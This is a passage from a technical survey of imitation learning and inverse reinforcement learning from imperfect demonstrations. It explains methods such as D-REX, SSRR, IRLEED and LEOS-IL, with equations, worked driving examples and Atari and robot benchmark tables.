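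With the workers' rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games. In a separate test on Hopper, the researchers swapped neighbouring runs in the true ranking and found that T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. It tolerated 37% on Beam Rider but failed completely on Enduro at 41%. The share of wrong pairs is a poor predictor of success by itself. It probably matters more which pairs are wrong, since misordering two nearly equal demonstrations does little harm.

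Trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best player at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It lost to the best player at Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a long exploration game. *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes failures in such games partly to the difficulty of comparing excerpts from different stages of a long task.

Recording dates can rank demonstrations without a judge, but only if the demonstrator was improving over that time. When the researchers sorted the robot runs by date instead of by reward, T-REX reached 51.4 with HalfCheetah and 10.7 with Hopper from the same nine runs.

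### Noise as a substitute for a judge

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) works with unranked recordings and no dates. It makes worse versions of the demonstrator on purpose:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, a technique called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise.
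3. Rank every run above all the runs with more noise.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX and train a new policy on it.

A feature that is common in clean runs and rare in noisy ones gets a positive reward, and one that is equally common at every noise level gets none. The researchers generated 100 ranked runs from a single robot recording or ten Atari recordings.

Unlike Zheng's method, D-REX does not need a majority of good demonstrations. It requires only that the clone do better than random behaviour and get worse as the noise increases. However, it ranks the demonstrator at the top whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. If Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver supplied the recording, collisions would be more frequent in the runs without added noise than under random steering, and D-REX would learn to reward them. It would also reward a well-meaning driver's habitual mistake, because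 comparing runs at different noise levels can show how the demonstrator differs from chance, but not whether that difference is intentional.

Brown and colleagues support the assumption about noise with a calculation. Suppose the clone picks the best action with the same probability q in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. The expected share of bad actions is then

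1 − q(1 − ε).

With q at 0.6, the share of bad actions rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. This calculation doesn't include how much reward each bad action loses. The researchers also give an upper limit on the lost reward that rises with noise, but this doesn't prove that performance falls with every increase in noise.

Brown and colleagues found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The exception was in Atari games, where a clone without any noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never launch a new ball. They therefore used 2% as the lowest noise level.

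### When a learned reward is good enough

The theoretical condition for beating the demonstrator has nothing to do with noise. Brown and colleagues assume that the learned reward is linear in some features, possibly ones that a neural network computes, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Write J* for the best possible value under the true reward and J(D) for the demonstrations' average value. The learned policy is certain to outperform that average if

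J* − J(D) > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the best one. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state adds 0.2 to the right-hand side. If d is 0.1, the condition guarantees improvement only when the demonstrator's value is more than 0.3 below the best value, so a worse demonstrator leaves more room for error in the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A user cannot check it, because every quantity except γ depends on the true reward or the best policy.

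The experiments used two of the simulated robots and seven Atari games. The scores are again the best of three training runs. The last column shows a control in which the same learning algorithm received a reward of 1 for every time step it survived.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
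| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In Beam Rider, an agent trained without the demonstrations and rewarded only for staying alive achieved about two thirds of the gain. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The Enduro and Seaquest results are more convincing, because an agent can survive indefinitely in both games by doing nothing, and the agent trained on the survival reward learned practically nothing else.

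Inactivity was also a problem for D-REX, because some agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards. To prevent this, the researchers added four recordings of inactivity to each Atari game and ranked them below everything else. This ranking is a human quality label, though it takes very little effort to provide. The researchers acknowledged that it would be wrong for tasks where inaction is the safest choice.

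### The objection to equal steps

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but throws away the distances between them. Take three runs with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

ln(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + ln(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)),

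which is smallest when r₂ is halfway between the other two. With r₁ at 10 and r₃ at 0, the middle run gets 5 whether its noise level was 50% or 1%. A run with 1% noise is nearly the same as a clean one and should get almost 10.

The proof treats each total as a number the program can set freely. In practice, one network scores every state, so two runs that pass through similar states get similar totals, even if other totals would give a lower loss. D-REX also discarded pairs of robot runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, so it would never have compared runs with 0% and 1% noise. The theorem therefore shows that the loss pushes the totals towards equal steps, but experiments have to show how much harm this does.

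Chen and colleagues measured how trained policies deteriorated in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness varied with the task and the policy. A four-parameter sigmoid function explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Their remedy, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first runs adversarial IRL, which learns a rough reward and a policy together. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits a sigmoid σ(η) to the totals, where η is the noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward R to minimise the average of

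[R(τ) − σ(η)]²

over the noisy runs. A run with 1% noise now has a target close to that of a clean run. The sigmoid smooths out erratic scores, but the rough reward behind it still comes from a method that treats the demonstrator as nearly optimal. To make that reward more reliable on noisy behaviour, the researchers also injected noise while training it, in a variant called Noisy-AIRL.

The next table gives the correlation between learned and true reward, followed by the true scores of policies trained on the learned rewards. The second column shows results for D-REX using the same noisy runs as SSRR.

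| Robot | Correlation, D-REX | Correlation, D-REX with SSRR's runs | Correlation, SSRR | Best demonstration | Policy, D-REX | Policy, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

On Hopper, D-REX did nearly as well as SSRR when it had the same noisy runs, so most of the improvement in correlation came from better runs. When SSRR used D-REX's cloned runs, its correlation on Hopper was −0.05. The objection to equal steps therefore explains only part of the gap, although on Ant the new loss made a large difference with the same runs. The policy scores are optimistic for both methods because the researchers trained five rewards with each and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which requires knowing the true reward.

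In a test on a physical robot, SSRR learned a topspin table tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball's downward acceleration, including gravity, was 14% greater. SSRR succeeded on 75% of strokes, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL.

### Newer scores and other ways to use noise

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) identified two problems with random noise. How much it worsens performance depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and random actions produce only some of the ways to perform badly. They tried more systematic ways of degrading a policy and obtained rewards that correlated with the true reward at least as well as SSRR's.

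*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRASRL, which keeps D-REX's cloned runs and ranking loss. It adds a second loss that uses the difference between two noise levels to measure how far apart the runs should be. DRASRL also scores each moment in the context of the moments around it. Li, Pan and colleagues reran D-REX for comparison and averaged three training runs instead of reporting the best.

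| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | DRASRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 1,724 | 4,956 |
| Hopper | 1,319 | 1,316 | 2,073 |
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 4,675 | 6,157 |
| Breakout | 230 | 234 | 262 |
| Pong | 20 | 1.3 | 17.8 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 21,934 | 125,903 |
| Seaquest | 780 | 773 | 995 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 806 | 1,641 |

Measured this way, D-REX failed to beat the best demonstration in four of the eight tasks. SSRR scored 1,991 on HalfCheetah and 1,477 on Hopper, far below the 2,853 and 3,298 in its own paper, although the demonstrations were of similar quality. Li and colleagues trained the final policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so scores from separate papers are hard to compare. They cite a 2021 study by Cui and colleagues, which found that SSRR benefits mainly from training the reward function to score noisier behavior lower, not from the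 sigmoid. If so, D-REX gained more from its central assumption than it lost through its treatment of the distances.

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports a score of 11,453 on Beam Rider with a method that encourages exploration and uses no ranking. The demonstrations averaged 1,918. When half of the actions in the demonstrations were random, the method still scored 10,735.

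Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, reran T-REX with 100 demonstrations of mixed quality per task, sorted into four ranks. T-REX scored 1,335 on Hopper, where the demonstrations averaged 858. But it scored only 20 on a two-legged walking task, where the demonstrations averaged 891, and −569 on a lunar landing task, where human demonstrations averaged 173. With a reward built from hand-chosen features, T-REX scored 2,657 on Hopper, the highest of any method in the study.

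Shah and colleagues' own method trains a policy to outdo the demonstrations on every cost feature at once, without learning a reward function. The version that trains in the simulator scored 1,688 on the walking task and 193 on the human landings. The researchers also noticed a side effect of optimising a single learned total. When balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had, which the demonstrators might not have accepted.

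Noise can also help choose between reward functions written by a language model. *PROF* (2025) adds noise to expert trajectories and selects the candidate reward function that most consistently scores the expert trajectories above both the noisy copies and a pool of unlabelled trajectories. It leaves the last step of each trajectory unchanged, because noise there could change whether the trajectory succeeds.

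## Estimating the skill of each demonstrator: Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025

Crowdsourced recordings often come with an account name or a player number. These identifiers show which recordings came from the same person, but not how skilled that person is, so they aren't quality labels. Zheng, Liu and Ni judged each taxi trip separately, and D-REX treats all its recordings as the work of one demonstrator. With identifiers, a learner can compare all of one person's recordings with everyone else's. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) used this in a method called IRLEED, which estimates how consistently each person acts and how far their goal is from the group's shared goal.

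### ILEED and random errors

IRLEED grew out of ILEED, an imitation learning method from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. ILEED learns a policy and no reward function. It assumes that demonstrator i follows the best policy π* some of the time and otherwise picks an action at random:

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / (number of actions).

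The program adjusts π* and every expertise level ρ_i together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Expertise can depend on the state, so the program can learn dishwashing from one person and vacuuming from another.

ILEED can learn well even when most demonstrators are poor. In one simulation, nine of ten demonstrators acted at random 99% of the time. On an obstacle course where a perfect run scores just under 1, ordinary behavioural cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91. A single expert was enough because random actions don't form a pattern that ILEED could learn in place of the best policy. In another simulation, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one of three tasks and almost random at the other two. ILEED combined their skills and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

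The gains were smaller with demonstrations from real people. Six operators of varying skill controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of their recordings, policies trained with ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, against 61.6% for the strongest form of behavioural cloning. On the full data set, both reached 78.0%.

Even when errors are random, the policy and the expertise levels can be hard to separate. Suppose every demonstrator picks one action 80% of the time and each of two others 10% of the time. They might have perfect expertise and follow a policy with those probabilities, or have an expertise of 0.7 and follow a policy that always picks the first action. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the true policy is the only best fit if the learner already knows which skills each state requires and the states' skills overlap enough.

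The assumption that errors are random is a bigger limitation, because some demonstrators make consistent mistakes, such as a driver who always brakes too late. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ILEED on mostly poor data whose mistakes came from a half-trained policy. ILEED did about as badly as ordinary cloning on most tasks.

### A precision and a bias for each person

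IRLEED adds a way to be consistently wrong. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · f, but demonstrator i acts on a personal version of it,

r_i = (θ + ε_i) · f,

where ε_i is that person's bias. The demonstrator then chooses actions by the Boltzmann model,

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a)),

with a personal inverse temperature β_i, which Beliaev and Pedarsani call precision. Q_i is the value of an action under r_i, computed on the assumption that the person will go on choosing in the same noisy way. If every bias is zero and every precision is 1, this is maximum-entropy IRL.

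A large enough ε_i can reverse a preference, so this model can represent someone who consistently wants the opposite of everyone else, whereas Zheng's reliability α can only discount an opponent's actions.

To fit all these numbers, the program climbs the log-likelihood of the recordings. Write g_i for the average feature totals in demonstrator i's recordings minus the totals that the current model of that person predicts. The three slopes are

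- for the shared weights θ: the sum of β_i g_i over all demonstrators;
- for the bias ε_i: β_i g_i;
- for the precision β_i: (θ + ε_i) · g_i.

Suppose the features are progress along the road and closeness to the car in front. The model currently gives one driver the weights 1 and −0.4 and a precision of 0.5. It predicts 5 units of progress and 1.5 of closeness, but the recordings average 4 and 2, so g_i is (−1, 0.5).

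The slope for the driver's bias is half of that, (−0.5, 0.25). The program therefore lowers the driver's personal weight on progress and raises the one on closeness until the predictions match the recordings, which is ordinary feature matching for one person.

The shared weights receive the same adjustment, added to the adjustments from all the other drivers. They stop changing when the adjustments sum to zero, which means that the predicted feature totals match the recorded ones on average, weighted by precision. For the same gap between predicted and recorded totals, a driver with a precision of 2 contributes an adjustment four times as large as this driver's.

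The slope for precision is the total reward of the recordings minus that of the model's predicted driving, both measured by this driver's own standards. Here it is (4 − 0.8) − (5 − 0.6) = 3.2 − 4.4 = −1.2. The slope is negative because the model overestimates the driver's competence, so the precision falls. It would have risen if the recordings had earned a higher total reward than the predictions.

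Precision measures how consistently people pursue their own version of the reward, not how good that version is. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver would therefore have high precision, and only the bias term can keep that driver from having a large influence on the shared reward.

### What the likelihood cannot separate

The slopes reveal a problem with that protection. The same gap β_i g_i pushes both the shared weights and the personal bias, so the likelihood gives no reason to assign it to one rather than the other. Demonstrator i's action probabilities depend only on the product

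u_i = β_i (θ + ε_i).

A shared reward of zero fits perfectly if each person's bias ε_i contains all of their preferences. Any other shared reward also fits, with suitable biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights maximise the likelihood but say that other weights do too.

IRLEED chooses among the solutions by adding an ℓ2 penalty, which grows with the square of each bias. The version for large problems replaces the weighted sums with neural networks and penalises the outputs of the bias networks with a weight of 0.01. The training procedure also favours the shared part. In the experiments with neural networks, the program multiplied the bias networks' outputs by 0.01 and trained those networks at a tenth of the usual learning rate. In the grid world, it fitted θ to convergence before fitting the biases and precisions, and ran this cycle twice.

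An example with three drivers shows the effect of the penalty. The true weights are 1 for progress and −0.4 for closeness, because tailgating is dangerous. The learner is given each driver's precision, which is 1, and has enough recordings to determine each u_i. The drivers' biases on closeness are 0, +0.6 and −0.6, so they act as if its weight were −0.4, +0.2 and −1.0. The second driver likes tailgating, and the third fears it far too much. The penalty selects the shared weight with the smallest total squared bias, which is the mean of the three drivers' weights, −0.4, so the learner recovers the true reward.

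If all three drivers instead have a bias of +0.6, they all act as if closeness had a weight of +0.2. The true explanation has a penalty of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, while a shared weight of +0.2 with no biases has a penalty of zero. The learner therefore chooses the second explanation and rewards tailgating.

| Drivers' biases on closeness | Weights they act on | Learned shared weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|
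| 0, +0.6, −0.6 | −0.4, +0.2, −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

More recordings, or more drivers with the same bias, would not help. Each action has the same probability under both explanations, so no method that uses only this behaviour could tell them apart without further assumptions. The penalty amounts to assuming that people's biases average out.

That differs from assuming that most people are right. In the earlier example with actions A and B, good demonstrators have a reward difference of 2.94, and an opposed minority has −2.94. If the minority is 10% of the group, pooling everybody's choices gives an estimate of 1.82. With every precision fixed at 1 and a weak penalty, IRLEED would average the personal differences instead and get 2.36. This is better but still too low, because a squared penalty penalizes large biases heavily and so moves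 the shared reward towards the people who have them. With a 30% minority, IRLEED would estimate 1.18, compared with 0.75 from pooling. A penalty on the absolute size of the biases would select the median, which is 2.94 in both cases.

### Telling carelessness from bias

The penalty also has to separate precision from bias. Low precision shrinks all of a person's weights by the same factor, while a bias can change their ratio. If a fourth driver acts on the weights 0.5 and −0.2, the learner could assume a precision of 0.5 and no bias, or a precision of 1 and a bias of (−0.5, +0.2). The first explanation incurs no penalty, so the learner chooses it and treats the driver as careless. With only one feature, there would be no ratio to compare, and the learner couldn't distinguish a careless driver from one who cared less about that feature.

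When the precisions are unknown, the learner can mistake part of a driver's bias for precision. For the driver who acts on the weights 1 and −1.0, a precision of 1 gives a bias of (0, −0.6) and a penalty of 0.36. A precision of 1.43 with a bias of (−0.3, −0.3) predicts the same behaviour, but the penalty is only 0.18. The learner then attributes part of this driver's fear of tailgating to consistency and infers a lack of interest in progress that the driver doesn't have.

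As with a single inverse temperature, the data do not determine the overall scale. Halving every reward and bias and doubling every precision cuts the penalty to a quarter, so in principle the penalty favours ever smaller rewards. In the neural network experiments, training limited this by starting each precision at a standard value and changing it slowly.

### Grid world and control tasks

Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned reward itself only in the grid world experiment. Five simulated demonstrators moved around a grid with rewards in three corners. Their precisions came from a uniform distribution starting at zero, and their biases from a normal distribution centred on zero. The researchers tried 121 combinations of typical precision and bias, with 40 trajectories from each demonstrator and 100 repetitions per combination.

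On average, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better than those of maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were consistent but biased. When demonstrators were erratic, both methods could do well, but IRLEED tolerated larger biases. In one example, biased demonstrators visited the top left corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED removed the excess.

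Each bias in this test was drawn independently around zero, which satisfied the assumption behind the penalty. The average of five such biases is typically 45% as large as a single bias, and the average of 20 would be 22% as large. None of the 121 combinations included a bias that all the demonstrators shared.

The researchers built IRLEED on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ) for two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. IQ learns a single function Q that determines both a reward and a policy, and can work from recordings alone. Each data set came from three simulated demonstrators, each biased by adding a randomly initialised neural network to a good Q function. The table shows average returns as a proportion of the best demonstrator's return, for methods that learned without access to the simulator.

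| Task | Demonstrators | Best demonstrator's return | Average demonstrator | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Erratic and biased | 260 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole | Erratic only | 500 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Cartpole | Biased only | 411 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Cartpole | Clean | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lunar Lander | Erratic and biased | 171 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
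| Lunar Lander | Erratic only | 213 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Lunar Lander | Biased only | 166 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Lunar Lander | Clean | 277 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED gained most where the demonstrators were both erratic and biased. In Lunar Lander, it was the only method to beat the best demonstrator whenever there was bias, while ILEED, which cannot represent bias, fell about 15% short. The paper reports that IRLEED outperformed ILEED in all three flawed settings on both tasks, but their Cartpole averages are equal in two of those settings. One of these ties was unavoidable because the best demonstrator had reached the maximum score of 500.

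With clean data, IRLEED did about as well as IQ. The pattern was similar when the methods could also train in the simulator. With erratic and biased demonstrators in Lunar Lander, IQ reached 0.68 times the best demonstrator's return, and IRLEED reached 1.28 times.

### The human recordings

For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a simulated expert with recordings of skilled human players. The human recordings were screenshots from web browsers, so their colours and timing didn't match the simulator's. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

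| Game | Training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Both | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Space Invaders | Simulated expert only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders | Humans only | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| Q*bert | Both | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |
| Q*bert | Simulated expert only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Q*bert | Humans only | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |

On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED, averaged over the two games. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score by 18% in Space Invaders and 16% in Q*bert, while IQ hardly benefited.

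This is good evidence that IRLEED can use data from mismatched sources, but weak evidence that it can estimate people's skill. The humans played better than the simulated expert, averaging 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Q*bert, but their recordings were poor training data because of how they were made. The bias term was probably correcting for the colours and timing, and the experiment did not compare people of different ability. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues' robot-arm data, with six operators grouped by skill, would have been a more direct test of skill estimation.

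The last experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The data came in equal amounts from an expert policy with a return of 3,457, a partly trained policy with 2,121 and a barely trained one with 216. IRLEED learned a better policy than IQ from the mixture, but both did better when trained on the expert's data alone. A single label identifying the expert would have helped more here than estimating the demonstrators' precisions and biases.

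Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL. Outside the grid world, they evaluate policies rather than rewards, and a policy can score well even if the reward it was trained on would fail in a different environment.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

Real people share biases. Hong and Bhatia cite psychological studies in which people underestimated the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimated their control over random events. People also tend to overvalue rewards that arrive soon. If all the drivers in a data set underestimate how far a car travels while braking, they will all follow too closely. IRLEED could then learn the positive weight on closeness from the example above, although none of them wants to be close to another car.

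Mistakes can cause trouble even when some demonstrators don't make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* includes a test on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the other 19. Its baseline was a maximum-entropy method with a fixed inverse temperature and no bias terms. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the suboptimality of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. With all 20 demonstrators, each portal had one who knew how to use it and 19 who ignored it. The test did not include IRLEED, but IRLEED's penalty would face the same difficulty, because the average demonstrator's behaviour at each portal is wrong.

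Researchers may not notice a shared bias in human data. In simulations they can compare the learned reward with the true one, but *Human irrationality* points out that nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. If researchers infer it from behaviour using a wrong assumption about the person's biases, the results will agree with that assumption.

Tasks with known rewards can reveal a bias that all the demonstrators share. If an instructor tells the three drivers that closeness has a weight of −0.4 on a test course and they still drive as if it were +0.2, their shared bias is +0.6. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) studied how to learn a systematic bias both with and without such tasks, using simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Correcting for a bias measured this way depends on the bias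 staying the same across tasks. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted an inverse temperature to simulated people under many reward functions, the fitted value was stable for short-sighted people but varied more for optimists. A correction from the test course is therefore safer for drivers who plan too few seconds ahead than for drivers who expect the car in front never to brake.

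## Sorting unlabelled data with a handful of expert answers: Pan and colleagues, 2026

Recordings alone do not show whose goal is right, so IRLEED assumes that people's biases average out. An expert could decide whose goal is right if the questions were few and easy, and Pan and colleagues asked only five. Their method, LEOS-IL (Latent Expertise and Optimality Scoring based Imitation Learning), first sorts 30,000 unlabelled state-action pairs, each one action taken in one state, into two groups. The expert's answers then show which group is good. Two earlier methods that modelled the data in much the same way needed either far more labels or far better data.

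### Confidence scores for a fifth of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, treated a data set as a mixture of state-action pairs, some from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. Their quality label is a confidence score r, the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy. Giving these scores takes less skill than demonstrating, just as basketball fans can often recognise a good move that they couldn't make themselves.

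Let r be a pair's score and a the share of pairs that are optimal. By Bayes' theorem, weighting each pair by r/a turns the mixture into the optimal policy's occupancy measure, the normalised discounted frequency with which that policy visits each pair. If a third of the pairs are optimal, a pair with a score of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and one with a score of 0.1 counts 0.3 times. The average score is an estimate of a, so the same labels are used to estimate both r and a.

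Wu and colleagues assumed that people would score only some of the state-action pairs, 20% in the experiments. One of their two algorithms, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL on the data, weighted by score. The other, IC-GAIL, leaves the bad behaviour in the data and mixes the same proportion of bad behaviour into the learner's data. The two mixtures match only if the learner's own behaviour matches that of the optimal policy.

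On five simulated robots, with a third of the data optimal, both algorithms did much better than GAIL without scores, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. For HalfCheetah, this took 500 scored pairs and 2,000 unscored ones. The scores came from a classifier trained in advance, though, not from people. Random noise in the scores did little harm on the four-legged Ant, but that doesn't test the effect of a person who misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake in every score.

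Confidence scores of this kind are also hard to get. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had none when it reran both algorithms, so it used each demonstrator's normalised true reward instead, though anyone who could measure that reward would have little need for imitation learning.

### Two classifiers and a good majority

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, needed no scores because they assumed that more than half of the pairs come from an expert. Like GAIL, their method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from a comparison set, and rewards the learner for behaviour that resembles a demonstration. GAIL's comparison set contains only the learner's own behaviour. In RIL-Co, demonstrated pairs that look non-expert account for half of the set's total weight.

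The classifier learns to favour whatever is more common in the demonstrations than in the comparison set. Write E for the expert share of the demonstrations and κ for the share of the learner's behaviour that matches the expert's. If the pairs that look non-expert really are, the expert share of the comparison set is κ/2, so the classifier favours expert behaviour as long as

E > κ/2.

As the learner improves, κ rises from about 0 towards 1, and the condition holds throughout training only if E is above 0.5. With E at 0.7, the demonstrations always contain more expert behaviour than the comparison set. With E at 0.4, the classifier favours non-expert behaviour once κ passes 0.8, so a nearly finished learner would start to get worse.

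RIL-Co finds the pairs that look non-expert by splitting the data in half and training a classifier on each half. Each classifier selects training pairs for the other, because a classifier trained on its own predictions tends to become overconfident about its mistakes.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on 10,000 pairs from a well-trained policy, plus up to 7,500 from five less trained ones. RIL-Co did best among the methods they compared when about 20% or more of the pairs were bad, while GAIL tended to do better on clean data. At most 43% of the pairs were bad, so the experiments never tested the method outside its main assumption.

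### From authorship to quality

LEOS-IL uses the demonstrators' identities, as IRLEED does, so it needs neither scores nor a majority of good demonstrations. It assumes that everyone mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. A person's skill is the share of their state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. The suboptimal policy can include consistent mistakes, whereas ILEED treats errors as random.

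If Ann has a skill of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, and each contributes the same number of pairs, an action typical of the optimal policy probably came from Ann. A classifier that predicts who produced each pair therefore contains information about quality, and training it requires only the names attached to the recordings.

The conversion from authorship to quality comes from Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. Let x be the probability that a pair is optimal, mᵢ demonstrator i's share of the data and eᵢ that person's skill. The probability that demonstrator i produced the pair is

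P(i) = mᵢ[(eᵢ − t)x + t(1 − eᵢ)] / Σⱼ mⱼ[(eⱼ − t)x + t(1 − eⱼ)].

Here t is the target skill, the share of optimal pairs in the setting where the score will be used. Pan and colleagues set t to 0.5, which gives good and bad behaviour equal weight. For Ann and Ben, the formula then reduces to

P(Ann) = 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6x + 0.2.

If the classifier gives Ann a 74% chance of having produced a pair, x is 0.9. If it gives her 50%, x is 0.5.

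Lu and colleagues designed the formula for cases where the proportions are known, such as patient records from regions with published disease rates. Nobody has published Ann's and Ben's skills, so LEOS-IL estimates them as it goes along:

1. Guess a skill between 0.1 and 0.9 for every demonstrator.
2. Train a network that outputs x for each pair, adjusting it until the formula predicts the demonstrators' identities as well as possible.
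3. Set each person's skill to the share of their pairs for which x is above 0.5.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds. If the estimated skills come out almost equal, start again with new guesses.
5. Ask an expert whether a few pairs are optimal. If most of the answers contradict the scores, replace every x with 1 − x and every skill with 1 minus that skill.

The restart in step 4 is necessary because a program that trains on its own labels can end up giving everybody nearly the same skill estimate. It is triggered when the variance of the estimates falls below 0.0005, a standard deviation of about two percentage points. As a result, the method cannot accept a group whose skills really are nearly equal.

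### How good and bad can trade places

Step 5 is necessary because a second explanation of Ann's and Ben's recordings fits just as well. Give Ann a skill of 0.2 and Ben 0.8, and replace x with 1 − x:

P(Ann) = 0.2(1 − x) + 0.8x = 0.6x + 0.2.

The two explanations make the same prediction for every pair. One rates a certain action as 90% likely to be optimal and the other rates it as 10% likely, yet both give Ann a 74% chance of having produced it. Neither more recordings nor a better classifier would help tell them apart. The theory of reward learning has a more general form of this ambiguity.

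Assuming that most pairs are good would not help either, since exactly half of Ann's and Ben's combined pairs are optimal. In the harder of Pan and colleagues' two tests, 90% of the pairs are bad, so a majority rule would pick the wrong group.

On Ant, when skills were spread widely, the final policy earned an average reward of 5,434 after one question and 6,085 after five. When all the skills were low, it earned 5,810 and 5,932. Pan and colleagues consider these results comparable and attribute them to the classifier's accuracy of over 99%, but that accuracy holds only for the widely spread skills. In the main low-skill experiment, accuracy on Ant was 90%. At that level, a single randomly chosen pair would mislead the learner one time in ten, while the majority of five answers would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With only five training runs per setting, the experiments could easily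 miss a failure that occurs once in ten runs, so asking five questions is a sensible precaution that takes little extra effort.

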